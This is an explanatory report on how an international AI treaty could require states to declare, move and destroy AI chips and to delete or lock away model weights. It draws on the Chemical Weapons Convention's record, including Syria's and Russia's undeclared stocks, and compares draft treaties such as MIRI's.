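# Declaring and Destroying AI Chips and Model Weights under an International Treaty

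## Model weights, AI chips and what verification must show

Several groups have drafted international treaties on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with obligations modeled on arms control agreements. A state that joined would declare its computing hardware by formally reporting the type, quantity and location to a treaty body. It would then move that hardware to monitored sites and destroy part of it under supervision. Related proposals would require it to delete or lock away any AI models the treaty prohibits. The main precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires its parties to declare their chemical weapons and the plants that produced them, and to destroy both under international inspection.

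Declaring or destroying chips and model weights does little to reassure a rival government that cannot check it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. How hard verification is depends on whether inspectors are looking for chips, which are physical objects that must be bought and powered, or model weights, which are files.

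### Chips and clusters

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that a US commission on China wrote for Congress, explains that GPUs perform many calculations at the same time. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), for the large matrix calculations that AI models consist of. The H100, a GPU from the American company NVIDIA, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and analysts use it as their standard for comparison.

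They need one because chips differ so much in speed that a bare count misleads. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts every type into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Speed here means operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format now common in AI work. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI acknowledges that the unit is an imperfect proxy, since it is based on specifications and real performance can fall short of them. That imprecision could be acceptable in a treaty, but the formula would have to be fixed in advance, because whether a small installation falls under the rules may depend on it. The draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),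 a research organisation in Berkeley, sets its threshold at 16 H100-equivalents.

A cluster is a set of chips joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job. The largest clusters fill purpose-built data centres, which are hard to overlook. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that ten megawatts of power supports roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon and Anthropic run the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), at New Carlisle. It had a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. The New Carlisle figure is an estimate and could be off by a factor of 1.4, but the site would be conspicuous even at the low end. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

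### Training, running and the size of a model

Training turns a large body of data into a working model. In rough outline, a language model starts as an enormous set of numbers with random values. Software feeds it a passage of text, the model predicts the next fragment, and the software measures the error and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The software repeats this with passage after passage, through trillions of fragments.

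Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers performed during the run. H100-equivalents instead measure how fast a cluster can compute. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific review.

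The number means little until one divides it by the speed of a chip. Suppose that an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, a plausible rate once one allows for delays in moving data. Then:

- one chip would need close to 8,000 years for 10^26 FLOP;
- 10,000 chips would need about 290 days;
- 100,000 chips would need about 29 days.

A training run at this scale occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and a state that wants to finish quickly needs a very large building to house enough chips.

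Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and they make the model what it is. The USCC glossary counts weights as one of several kinds of learned parameter, but in everyday use the word covers all of them. Weights are stored in fairly small, ordinary files that anyone with access can copy exactly. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's technical description, *Kimi K3*, gives the format of the weights as 4 bits per number. The total is 11.2 trillion bits, or about 1.4 terabytes (TB), which fits on a few ordinary disks and takes a little over three hours to send over a one-gigabit internet connection. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models, those whose developers have published the weights, at around 1 TB.

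Running a trained model to get answers is called inference, and one copy of a model needs very little hardware for it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a single cluster of a few GPUs to run. Kimi K2.6, the predecessor of K3, has a trillion parameters, according to the news item *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*. *AI Mindmeld* (2026) used only eight of NVIDIA's H200 chips to train small add-on components for K2.6, at 12 hours each, which is more demanding than inference. Serving millions of customers takes big data centres, but a government or criminal group that wants one working copy can do without them.

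### Chips, weights or both

This difference in bulk is why most drafts begin with hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons for doing so. Frontier AI requires computing power, large installations are detectable, governments can deny someone chips whereas data and algorithms spread by copying, inspectors can measure computing power, and few companies control it. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used in those chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print their finest circuits. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

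A rule on chips becomes less effective over time because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Barnett collects estimates of this saving that range from a factor of 3 to 60 per year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 10^24 after four years, and could be trained on a much smaller and less conspicuous cluster. Barnett proposes restricting the research as well, which brings its own difficulties.

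Weights, unlike chips, are a target because they are the finished capability. Once a prohibited model exists, destroying the cluster that trained it achieves little, because a few chips elsewhere can run it. Since 2022, US export controls have limited Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips, and the laboratories feel the shortage. But when Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, anyone could download them free (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*). An analyst in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* pointed out that publication in effect lets the model run on other people's chips.

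A treaty that covered only weights would have the opposite gap, since a state that kept its clusters could train the model again. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers both weapons and production plants for much the same reason. Barnett therefore concludes that dangerous models should be stopped before anyone trains them. Once a model has been trained, the authorities would have to monitor even small clusters, and no one has yet found a way to verify that every copy has been deleted. This argument depends on training continuing to need far more chips than inference, and Barnett acknowledges that future methods might narrow the difference.

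The drafts repeatedly use four easily confused terms for what happens to a declared item. Destruction makes a physical item permanently unusable for the prohibited purpose. Conversion alters a facility or material so that it serves only permitted purposes. Deletion removes every copy of a model's weights, which takes much more work than erasing one machine. Sealed custody keeps the weights in locked storage under joint control, so nobody has to prove they have been deleted.

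The choice among them affects breakout time, a term from nuclear diplomacy for how long a state that abandons the rules needs to reach the prohibited result. Inspectors have to detect the breach before that time runs out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, uses a narrower measure called conversion time, which is how long a state needs to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb if it has already built and tested everything else. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) puts this at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium, and it plans its inspections accordingly.

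The spread is even wider for AI. A state that has kept a hidden copy of the weights could have the model running within hours. A state that has only idle chips must first train a model, which by the calculations above would take a month with 100,000 H100s and most of a year with 10,000. If it has destroyed its chips, it must buy or make new ones before it can start training. All these periods shrink as training methods improve, so a treaty body would have to keep recalculating them.

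### Correctness and completeness

Whatever the material, a verifier must determine whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what the state declared is as it says, and complete, meaning that the state declared everything it has. Baker and colleagues divide the AI problem in the same way, into checking the declared uses of large-scale computing and making sure that there are no undeclared ones.

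More inspection effort reliably gives more confidence that a declaration is correct. Suppose a state declares one warehouse with 1,000 crates, each holding eight H100s. To test correctness, an inspector counts the crates, opens some of them, compares serial numbers with the list and plugs in a few chips to see that they work. If 50 of the crates held dummies, opening 60 at random would expose at least one dummy about 96% of the time. The IAEA glossary lists the nuclear versions of other tricks a state could use, such as borrowing material from another facility during the inspection. Inspectors can counter that by visiting both facilities on the same day.

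Now suppose the state has a second, undeclared warehouse across town. The inspector could open every crate in the first and find every chip in order without learning that the second exists. She needs other evidence. If the manufacturer's books show that it shipped 1,300 crates to the state, and customs records show that 100 were later exported, then 1,200 should remain. The state declared only 1,000, so it has to explain the other 200. Accountants of nuclear material call this comparison a material balance. It is a powerful tool, but it is only as reliable as the records, and smuggled crates don't appear in them. To find smuggled crates, the inspector depends on satellite pictures, electricity use, informants and luck.

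Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, working from public sources, has identified facilities that house only 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. That search looked only for large sites, and inspectors with declarations would find considerably more. Model weights are harder to account for than chips. An inspector could easily test a disk that held a model, but another copy could be hidden in a drawer, and no manufacturer keeps a record of how many copies exist.

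For decades the IAEA concentrated on material at the sites that states had declared. Then undeclared material and activities turned up at undeclared locations in some of the states it inspected, and in 1993 it began a programme to check whether states' declarations were complete as well. Even now, after weighing all the information it has about a state, the agency can conclude at most that it found no indication of undeclared material or activities. It acknowledges in its glossary that absolute assurance is impossible.

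Arms control has faced both questions with chemical agents, missiles and uranium, with mixed success. When declarations were incomplete, help often came from outside the inspectorate. According to the commentary in MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), intelligence from other governments helped the IAEA in the case of Iran's undeclared enrichment and led the agency to demand a special inspection over North Korea's undeclared plutonium production.

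## How the Chemical Weapons Convention declares and destroys weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and now has 193 parties. Inspectors have confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, but several declarations turned out to be incomplete. The inspectors belong to the Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. All member states sit in the OPCW's Conference, which takes the main decisions, and an Executive Council of 41 states supervises the work.

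### What a state declares

Under the OPCW's text of *Article III*, a state must submit its declaration within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it. The state must declare whether it has chemical weapons, exactly where they are and in what quantity, and whether any other state keeps weapons on its territory. It must also declare every plant that has produced chemical weapons since 1 January 1946, transfers of weapons or production equipment since then, and any laboratory or test site used mainly to develop such weapons. It may leave out weapons that it buried before 1977 and has not dug up, and weapons that it dumped at sea before 1985.

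The convention's verification annex is as binding as its articles. The annex's part on weapons, the OPCW's *A. Declarations*, requires a state to provide the coordinates of each storage site, a diagram showing the bunkers, and an inventory. The state must give the structural formula and total weight of each chemical and, for shells, the type, calibre, number, and weight of chemical in each. It must also declare any chemical it holds as a weapon that is on none of the treaty's lists, and report how toxic it is.

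Inspectors can use the production history to draw up a rough material balance, comparing what the plants made with what the state still holds. But all these figures come from the state under inspection. No outside supplier has independent records, so a government that falsifies its stock can falsify its production history to match.

### What counts as destruction, and how fast

The annex defines destruction as a process that converts the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for making weapons, and that leaves the munitions permanently unusable. A state may choose its own method, but it may not dump weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. These methods pollute, and someone could dig up a buried shell. Destruction must take place at a plant designed for it, where inspectors can follow the process.

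When a plant mixes sarin, a nerve agent, with water and caustic soda, the sarin breaks down into much less toxic compounds. A chemist could in theory use that residue as a starting material, so plants treat or burn it as well. The destruction is then "essentially irreversible" in the practical sense that anyone who wants new sarin has to start again with raw ingredients.

The deadlines depend on the type of weapon. Category 1 consists of weapons based on chemicals in Schedule 1, the treaty's list of agents with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, VX and sulfur mustard.

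| Category | What it covers | Destruction starts within | Interim targets | Finished within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons based on Schedule 1 chemicals | 2 years | 1% by year 3, 20% by year 5, 45% by year 7 | 10 years |
| 2 | Weapons based on all other chemicals | 1 year | Equal yearly shares, by weight | 5 years |
| 3 | Empty munitions, devices and related equipment | 1 year | Equal yearly shares, by fill volume or number of items | 5 years |

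The percentages are meant to address the fear that one side will disarm while its rival stalls. The annex calls the principle "levelling out". If one state starts with 40,000 tonnes and another with 1,000, they may have at most 32,000 and 800 left after five years, so the gap between them shrinks from 39,000 tonnes to 31,200. By year 7 it is down to 21,450. The first target is only 1 percent, so states can find out whether the plants and the inspections work before giving up much.

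A state that falls behind can ask for more time. Extending an interim target does not move the final date. To extend the final date, a state must apply by the end of year 9. If the Conference approves, the state must report on its progress every 90 days. No extension may run past year 15. States that join after the first ten years must destroy their weapons as soon as possible, on a timetable set by the Executive Council.

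### One batch of shells

A bunker might hold 2,000 artillery shells, each containing 5 kilograms of sulfur mustard, for a total of ten tonnes. The state declares them within the 30 days allowed. After that, under the OPCW's text of *Article IV*, the shells may leave the site only to go to a destruction plant. The state may still maintain them, but it may not replace the mustard or the shell casings.

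Soon after a state declares a bunker of mustard shells, inspectors arrive to count the shells and check the total against the declaration. They attach seals that will show whether anyone has removed shells. They also choose some shells for sampling and fix a unique tag to each, which shows any attempt to remove or alter it. Sampling may have to wait because opening a live mustard shell is dangerous, but inspectors must get the samples before destruction operations end. A state that filled some of its shells with water would therefore risk being caught if inspectors had chosen any of them.

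The shells may stay in the bunker for years. During that time, the OPCW monitors them with instruments on the site and inspects on dates the state cannot predict, with 48 hours' notice. A state could drive a few shells away in 48 hours, so the OPCW must rely on the seals and instruments to detect any removal between visits.

At least 270 days before a plant starts destroying weapons, the Secretariat gives the state a draft inspection plan. Its staff visit the plant at least 240 days before the start, and the Executive Council should finish reviewing the plan 180 days before. In the last 60 days, inspectors supervise the installation of their monitoring equipment, test it, and review the plant's engineering again to find any pipe or side door through which chemical agent could leave the process.

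At least four hours before a truck leaves the bunker with shells for destruction, the state must tell the head of the inspection team in writing what is on board and whether any of it carries a tag. Inspectors at the plant check the load on arrival and watch the area where the shells are held. They have the right to follow each stage of destruction, in person and with instruments, as the plant drains the shells, breaks down the mustard agent and cuts up or melts the casings. They also monitor the analysis of samples, including samples of the end products.

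Inspectors count the shells in storage again after each phase. If the plant has destroyed 1,200 of 2,000 shells, 800 should remain, and any other number needs an explanation. The Secretariat then confirms the state's report of what it destroyed. Once the bunker is empty, the OPCW removes its instruments. Within 30 days of destroying its whole stockpile, the state certifies that it has destroyed everything it declared. The final record rests on matching counts from the bunker and the plant, and on chemical evidence that the plant converted the mustard agent into something else.

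*Article V*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), sets out a similar procedure for production plants. A state must stop production at once and close each plant within 90 days. Under *Part V* of the OPCW's annex, workers close a plant by disconnecting the control equipment, bolting blank plates over the pipes and cutting the road and rail links for heavy transport. Between day 90 and day 120, inspectors compare the buildings and specialised equipment with the declared inventory and put on seals. They may return up to four times a year. The state has ten years from the treaty's start to demolish the plant, and inspectors check off each item in the inventory. In exceptional cases, the Conference may allow a state to convert a plant to peaceful use.

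The state that owns the weapons pays for their destruction and, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise, for the inspections too.

### 72,304 tonnes

The OPCW (2023) has verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of declared chemical weapons since 1997. Eight states had declared them, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. Russia had 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000, together about 94 percent of the total. A plant at Blue Grass, Kentucky, destroyed the last item, an M55 rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023.

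The timetable required destruction to end by April 2007. All five original possessor states missed that deadline, Albania by only a few months. South Korea and India finished in 2008 and 2009 with extensions. Russia, the United States and Libya then missed the 2012 limit, beyond which the treaty allows no extension. The Conference had expected this, and in late 2011 it let the three continue under stricter reporting. Russia finished in 2017. By then the United States had committed to finishing by 30 September 2023, and HDIAC, a US defence information centre, notes that it met that deadline.

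In the 1980s, American planners expected to spend less than two billion dollars to destroy the country's chemical weapons. The programme cost about 40 billion, or some 1.4 million dollars per tonne. Old munitions leaked, and each type needed its own machinery. People living near the depots fought against incinerators, so Congress made the army develop other methods for the last two sites.

An AI treaty with deadlines would probably face delays too, but the record of chemical weapons destruction suggests that other parties can tolerate them. The stockpiles that missed their deadlines were under seal in known places, and every government could see how much was left and how fast it was shrinking. Governments can accept that kind of delay more easily than doubt about whether a stockpile exists.

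### Why inspectors could check it

Inspection under the Convention worked in large part because chemical arsenals are heavy. An arsenal that could affect a war weighs hundreds or thousands of tonnes, fills bunkers and needs trucks to move. Inspectors who control the gates and weigh or count everything that passes through are unlikely to miss a significant part of it.

Inspectors could use chemistry to check that each item was real and had been destroyed. A laboratory can identify sarin, and the compounds it breaks down into, from a tiny sample, so destruction produces positive evidence. Erasing a disk leaves no such evidence, because a blank disk looks the same whatever it held before, and a copy made the previous day leaves no trace on it.

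Chemical weapons plants are also distinctive. Making nerve agents involves corrosive chemicals, and the agents are lethal to handle, so a full-scale factory has special reactors, ventilation and filling machines that inspectors can list and see demolished. The ingredients are less distinctive because many have ordinary industrial uses.

Production on a military scale is also slow. A state that has lost its stockpile and its factories needs a long time to replace them, so four inspections a year can be enough for a closed plant. The same schedule would be nearly worthless if a plant could replace the stockpile in a few days.

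AI chips share most of these advantages, but model weights have none once training ends. Even for chemical weapons, the advantages apply mainly to material that inspectors already know about.

### What the declarations left out

The 2023 announcement covered declared stockpiles. The Journal, an Irish news site, mentioned at the time that some states are believed to keep secret reserves. The OPCW can certify only what happened to declared items, not that a country has no secret reserves.

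A state's declaration can be wrong even if nobody lied. Albania was already a party to the convention when, in late 2002, its officials found about 16 tonnes of agent, mostly sulfur mustard, in a communist-era mountain bunker. Albania handled the discovery under the ordinary procedure, because Article IV requires a state to report, secure and destroy any weapons it discovers after its first declaration.

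Libya's omission was harder to excuse. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of sulfur mustard, along with ingredients and empty bombs. Inspectors verified the declaration and had watched the destruction of about half the mustard by the time the 2011 uprising began. After Gaddafi fell, the new authorities reported a further stock that included several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard. OPCW inspectors examined the shells in January 2012 and confirmed that they were chemical weapons. The additional mustard was less than two tonnes, but it was already loaded into munitions, whereas the mustard declared earlier had been in bulk containers. Libya had accurately reported the stocks that inspectors verified, but for seven years it had left out its most usable weapons.

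#### Syria

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Foreign ships took its declared chemicals out of the country in 2014. In January 2016, the OPCW said that all the weapons Syria had declared had been destroyed (CNN, 2016). Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production plants.

However, the OPCW never accepted the declaration as complete. Its staff kept finding gaps and contradictions, which they have grouped into 26 issues since 2014. They had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involve large quantities of chemical agent and munitions that Syria may have failed to declare or that inspectors could not verify.

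Chemical attacks continued in the meantime. In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several of them in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* noted that this was the first time the Secretariat had formally accused a party of using chemical weapons. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the attacks and to settle the open issues. Syria did neither, and in 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights. By then the OPCW had good evidence that the declaration was false but still could not locate the missing weapons.

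The situation changed when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been part of the programme. Its teams began visiting them in March 2025. Laboratories found chemical warfare agent in samples the teams took from decaying, buried barrels. In the Aleppo area, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The Secretariat began what the OPCW (2026) calls a comprehensive reassessment, with a full inventory of sites, equipment and munitions.

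In May 2026 a team visiting undeclared sites in northern and central Syria found dozens of bombs and rockets, chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, described what followed to the Security Council in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production plant, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. In July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights. In August inspectors compared the inventory with the new declaration and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction they had confirmed since 2014.

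The bombs were empty, so they count as Category 3, but they still matter as evidence. The US representative told the same meeting that the finds included M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets, similar to the weapons used at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and Ghouta in 2013.

Syria's state news agency reported that Syria gave the OPCW about 100,000 documents (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*). It also reported that a minister announced in November that Syria had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*). Yet 19 of the 26 issues were still open in the Secretariat's report of 24 November, according to Euronews (2026, *من مخلفات النظام السابق.. منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تتحقق من تدمير 42*).

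A cooperative government, new finds and a large volume of documents have not changed that number, because finding a bomb does not show how many there were. To close an issue, inspectors have to reconcile what Syria produced with what it used, destroyed and kept, more than a decade later and after a civil war. They have verified that undeclared munitions existed and that the barrels contained agent, but it is still unknown whether large amounts of agent remain. Assad's forces may have hidden the missing material, fired it or poured it away, and some of it may never have existed because the records were wrong.

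#### Russia

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile on 27 September 2017, and the OPCW confirmed it. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that summer after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight over Siberia, and laboratories in several countries found a Novichok in samples from him.

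OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the Salisbury poison but did not determine who had made it. Britain blames Russian military intelligence, and many governments conclude that Russia kept a Novichok stock or the means to make one. Russia denies this. The identity of the poison and the destruction of Russia's 40,000 declared tonnes are verified, while the existence of a hidden Russian programme is a strong inference from the origin of the chemical, the choice of victims and the police evidence. A change of government let inspectors into Libya and Syria, but Russia has had no such change.

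Better accounting probably would not have helped. If inspectors had accounted for 99.99 percent of a 40,000-tonne stockpile, four tonnes would still have been unaccounted for, and the poison used in Salisbury fitted into a perfume bottle. The Convention was built to remove arsenals that could decide battles, and at that scale a small error is harmless. But an assassin needs only a few millilitres, and model weights are similar in that a very small hidden store can be enough.

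In November 2019 the Conference added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, which removed any doubt that states have to declare them, but Russia has declared none.

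## What the draft AI treaties require states to declare, destroy or delete

In an AI treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, chips would correspond to production plants and model weights to weapons. The existing drafts have detailed rules for chips but very few for weights. The most complete draft, by MIRI, would require states to register their chips, get permission to move them and destroy discarded ones under supervision, but it does not require them to delete any models.

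Researchers and campaigners wrote these drafts on their own initiative, and they bind no government.

### Five proposals

The oldest draft treaty would set a compute cap, a limit on the computation used to train one model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) has 14 articles and draws on the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. They would also report "the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware". The treaty sets no minimum size for the concentrations that must be reported and no deadline for the reports, and it leaves inspections to later negotiations.

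MIRI's text has two versions. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence, AI far better than humans at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The drafters call the treaty an illustration and say they are "not well-versed in international law". In November 2025 four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revision, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has 15 articles and commentary on nearly all of them. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI included the agreement in its conference proceedings in July 2026.

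*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for large training runs but does not include draft treaty articles. Chip factories would report what they make and sell, and a central database would record each chip's owner, location and declared use. Chipmakers would have production quotas, similar to the yearly quotas American regulators set for controlled drugs. The paper suggests the OPCW as one possible model for the body that would track chip-making equipment.

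*A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and colleagues, relies more on licensing. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the hardware measures in eight proposals and report that this plan includes a registry of chip locations, on-site inspectors, licences for developers, official approval before training, and kill switches. Their comparison doesn't cover what the plan would do about weights. Of the eight proposals, only MIRI's draft would gather chips into monitored sites.

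Li, Zhu and Lyu, in *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, want regulators to look at weights and training records instead of hardware. They sort AI systems into legal tiers with a risk score:

R = α · log₁₀(C) + β · D + γ · A

C is the scale of computation, D the sensitivity of the data and A the system's autonomy, while α, β and γ set how much each counts. Because the score uses the logarithm of C, using a hundred times more computation adds only 2α to it. A small model with sensitive data and high autonomy could therefore score higher than a much larger one. An international body would check models with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement about a model is true without revealing the weights. This could work for models that a state submits, but the proofs give no information about models the state hides.

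| Draft | Declare | Move or switch off | Destroy | Delete weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Clusters go to monitored sites; chips go off if inspectors cannot verify their use | Broken and surplus chips, under supervision; a departing state must disable its clusters or send them abroad | No duty |
| Miotti | "Large concentrations" of hardware | No duty | No duty | No explicit duty, but a ban on possessing models above 10^24 FLOP |
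| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Factories, output and sales; each chip's owner and location | Chips stop or slow down when their licence runs out | Not among the listed mechanisms | Not among the listed mechanisms; new chips would encrypt weights |
| *A Narrow Path* | Chip locations and computing use | Kill switches | Not among the hardware measures in the comparison | Outside the scope of the comparison |
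| Li and colleagues | Focus on weights and training records | None in the outline | None in the outline | None in the outline; audits check compliance |

### Registers, transfers and scrap

MIRI's draft gives each state 120 days from the treaty's start to find every covered chip cluster on its territory, bring it into a declared site and submit a register, though an appendix allows about two years for the smallest clusters. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to one another. States must update it at least every 90 days.

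Suppose a company has 5,000 H100s in a data centre and another 40 in an office. The data centre can stay where it is, under private ownership, as long as inspectors can monitor it. The 40 chips in the office are also over the limit, and the company might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. It would have to give the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical staff, at least 14 days' notice and get its approval before moving the chips, and inspectors could watch the move.

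When one of the chips fails, it stays on the register as if it still worked until there is a certificate of destruction. Nobody may destroy it without supervision or salvage its parts without permission. If a state could remove chips from the register without proof, it could report 500 working chips as scrap and send them to a hidden site.

The duty to destroy therefore applies mostly to discarded chips. States may keep running existing models on working chips, and the draft has no equivalent of the Convention's staged deadlines for destroying 1, 20 and 45 percent of stockpiles. The proposal considers requiring states to destroy all AI chips but favors monitoring as a way to achieve the same goal at a lower cost.

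The treaty would place similar controls on the supply of new chips. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared cluster, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's Executive Council could also cap yearly production to prevent a state from building up a large reserve and then leaving the treaty.

Under Article VII, owners must switch off their chips if the technical body decides that its methods cannot rule out prohibited use, and someone must keep verifying that the chips stay off. Unlike a closed chemical weapons plant, an idle cluster needs continuous checks, because its owner could switch it back on in minutes.

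The Executive Council may also order a state that breaks the rules to give up chips. In the worst case, other states may sabotage or bomb its clusters, but they must stop once the state has verifiably surrendered or destroyed them.

### Why the line is at 16 chips

New training runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal under MIRI's draft, and those above 10^22 need approval. The limit on unregistered chips is there to make these totals hard to reach in secret. The drafters calculate how long 16 H100s would take:

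- An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers.
- At half utilisation, which allows for delays in moving data, an H100 working in the 8-bit format gets through 990 trillion operations a second.
- Sixteen of them manage 16 × 990 × 10^12, or about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second.
- At that rate, 10^22 operations take about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
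- A run of 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, which is two years.

MIRI calls these assumptions realistic but optimistic. If each chip sustained only 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the times would be 18 days and almost five years. Larger clusters get there much faster, as the drafters' assumptions show:

| H100-equivalents | 10^22 FLOP (approval needed above this) | 10^23 FLOP (limit for older models) | 10^24 FLOP (limit for new models) |
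|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days |

The 16-chip threshold works fairly well for new models, since few people would wait two years for a model that is out of date when it is finished. It works less well for models that predate the treaty. Further training of these is illegal above 10^23 FLOP, which 16 unregistered chips could reach in about ten weeks. Someone could therefore retrain a published model beyond the legal limit without ever owning enough chips to appear on a register.

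The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over a network. Two servers with eight H100s each have exactly 16 chips and need no declaration, but a third server in the same building brings all 24 under the treaty. States may not split up a cluster to avoid the rule or rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring.

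A cheat might still put 16 chips in each of 50 buildings. If the connections between them caused no delay, the 800 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. Slow connections used to make this impractical, but Al Ramiah and colleagues point to research at Google DeepMind in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Such a network would be illegal under MIRI's definition, but inspectors could miss it because, from outside, they might see only ordinary internet traffic between ordinary buildings.

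Lowering the threshold would help, and the drafters mention eight H100-equivalents as a possibility. The largest unregistered cluster would then need twice as long in each case. The lower threshold would also affect more people who have no interest in superintelligence. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory has.

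Two technical rules prevent easier forms of evasion. A chip's capacity is its speed multiplied by the number of bits it works with, so an H100 rates 15,840 whether its speed is measured at 16 bits (990 × 16) or 8 bits (1,980 × 8). An 8-bit operation also counts in full towards the training limits, so developers cannot double their allowance by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations.

### What changed after the book

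MIRI's November draft shifts most of the power to the United States and China. The book's version set up an international agency with a conference of all members and a 15-seat council that decided most matters by majority. In the November draft, the council starts with only those two countries. It acts only by consensus, and either country can veto the technical staff's decisions.

Several controls became stricter in the November draft. The book's version gave inspectors a right to observe chip transfers, but they now have to approve them. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could originally go ahead if the agency had not replied within 30 days. It now needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The November draft also adds the cap on chip production and allows mechanisms for the council to disable chips remotely. To match, the commentary on Article V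 now refers to making it easier to "disable" a violator's chips rather than destroy them.

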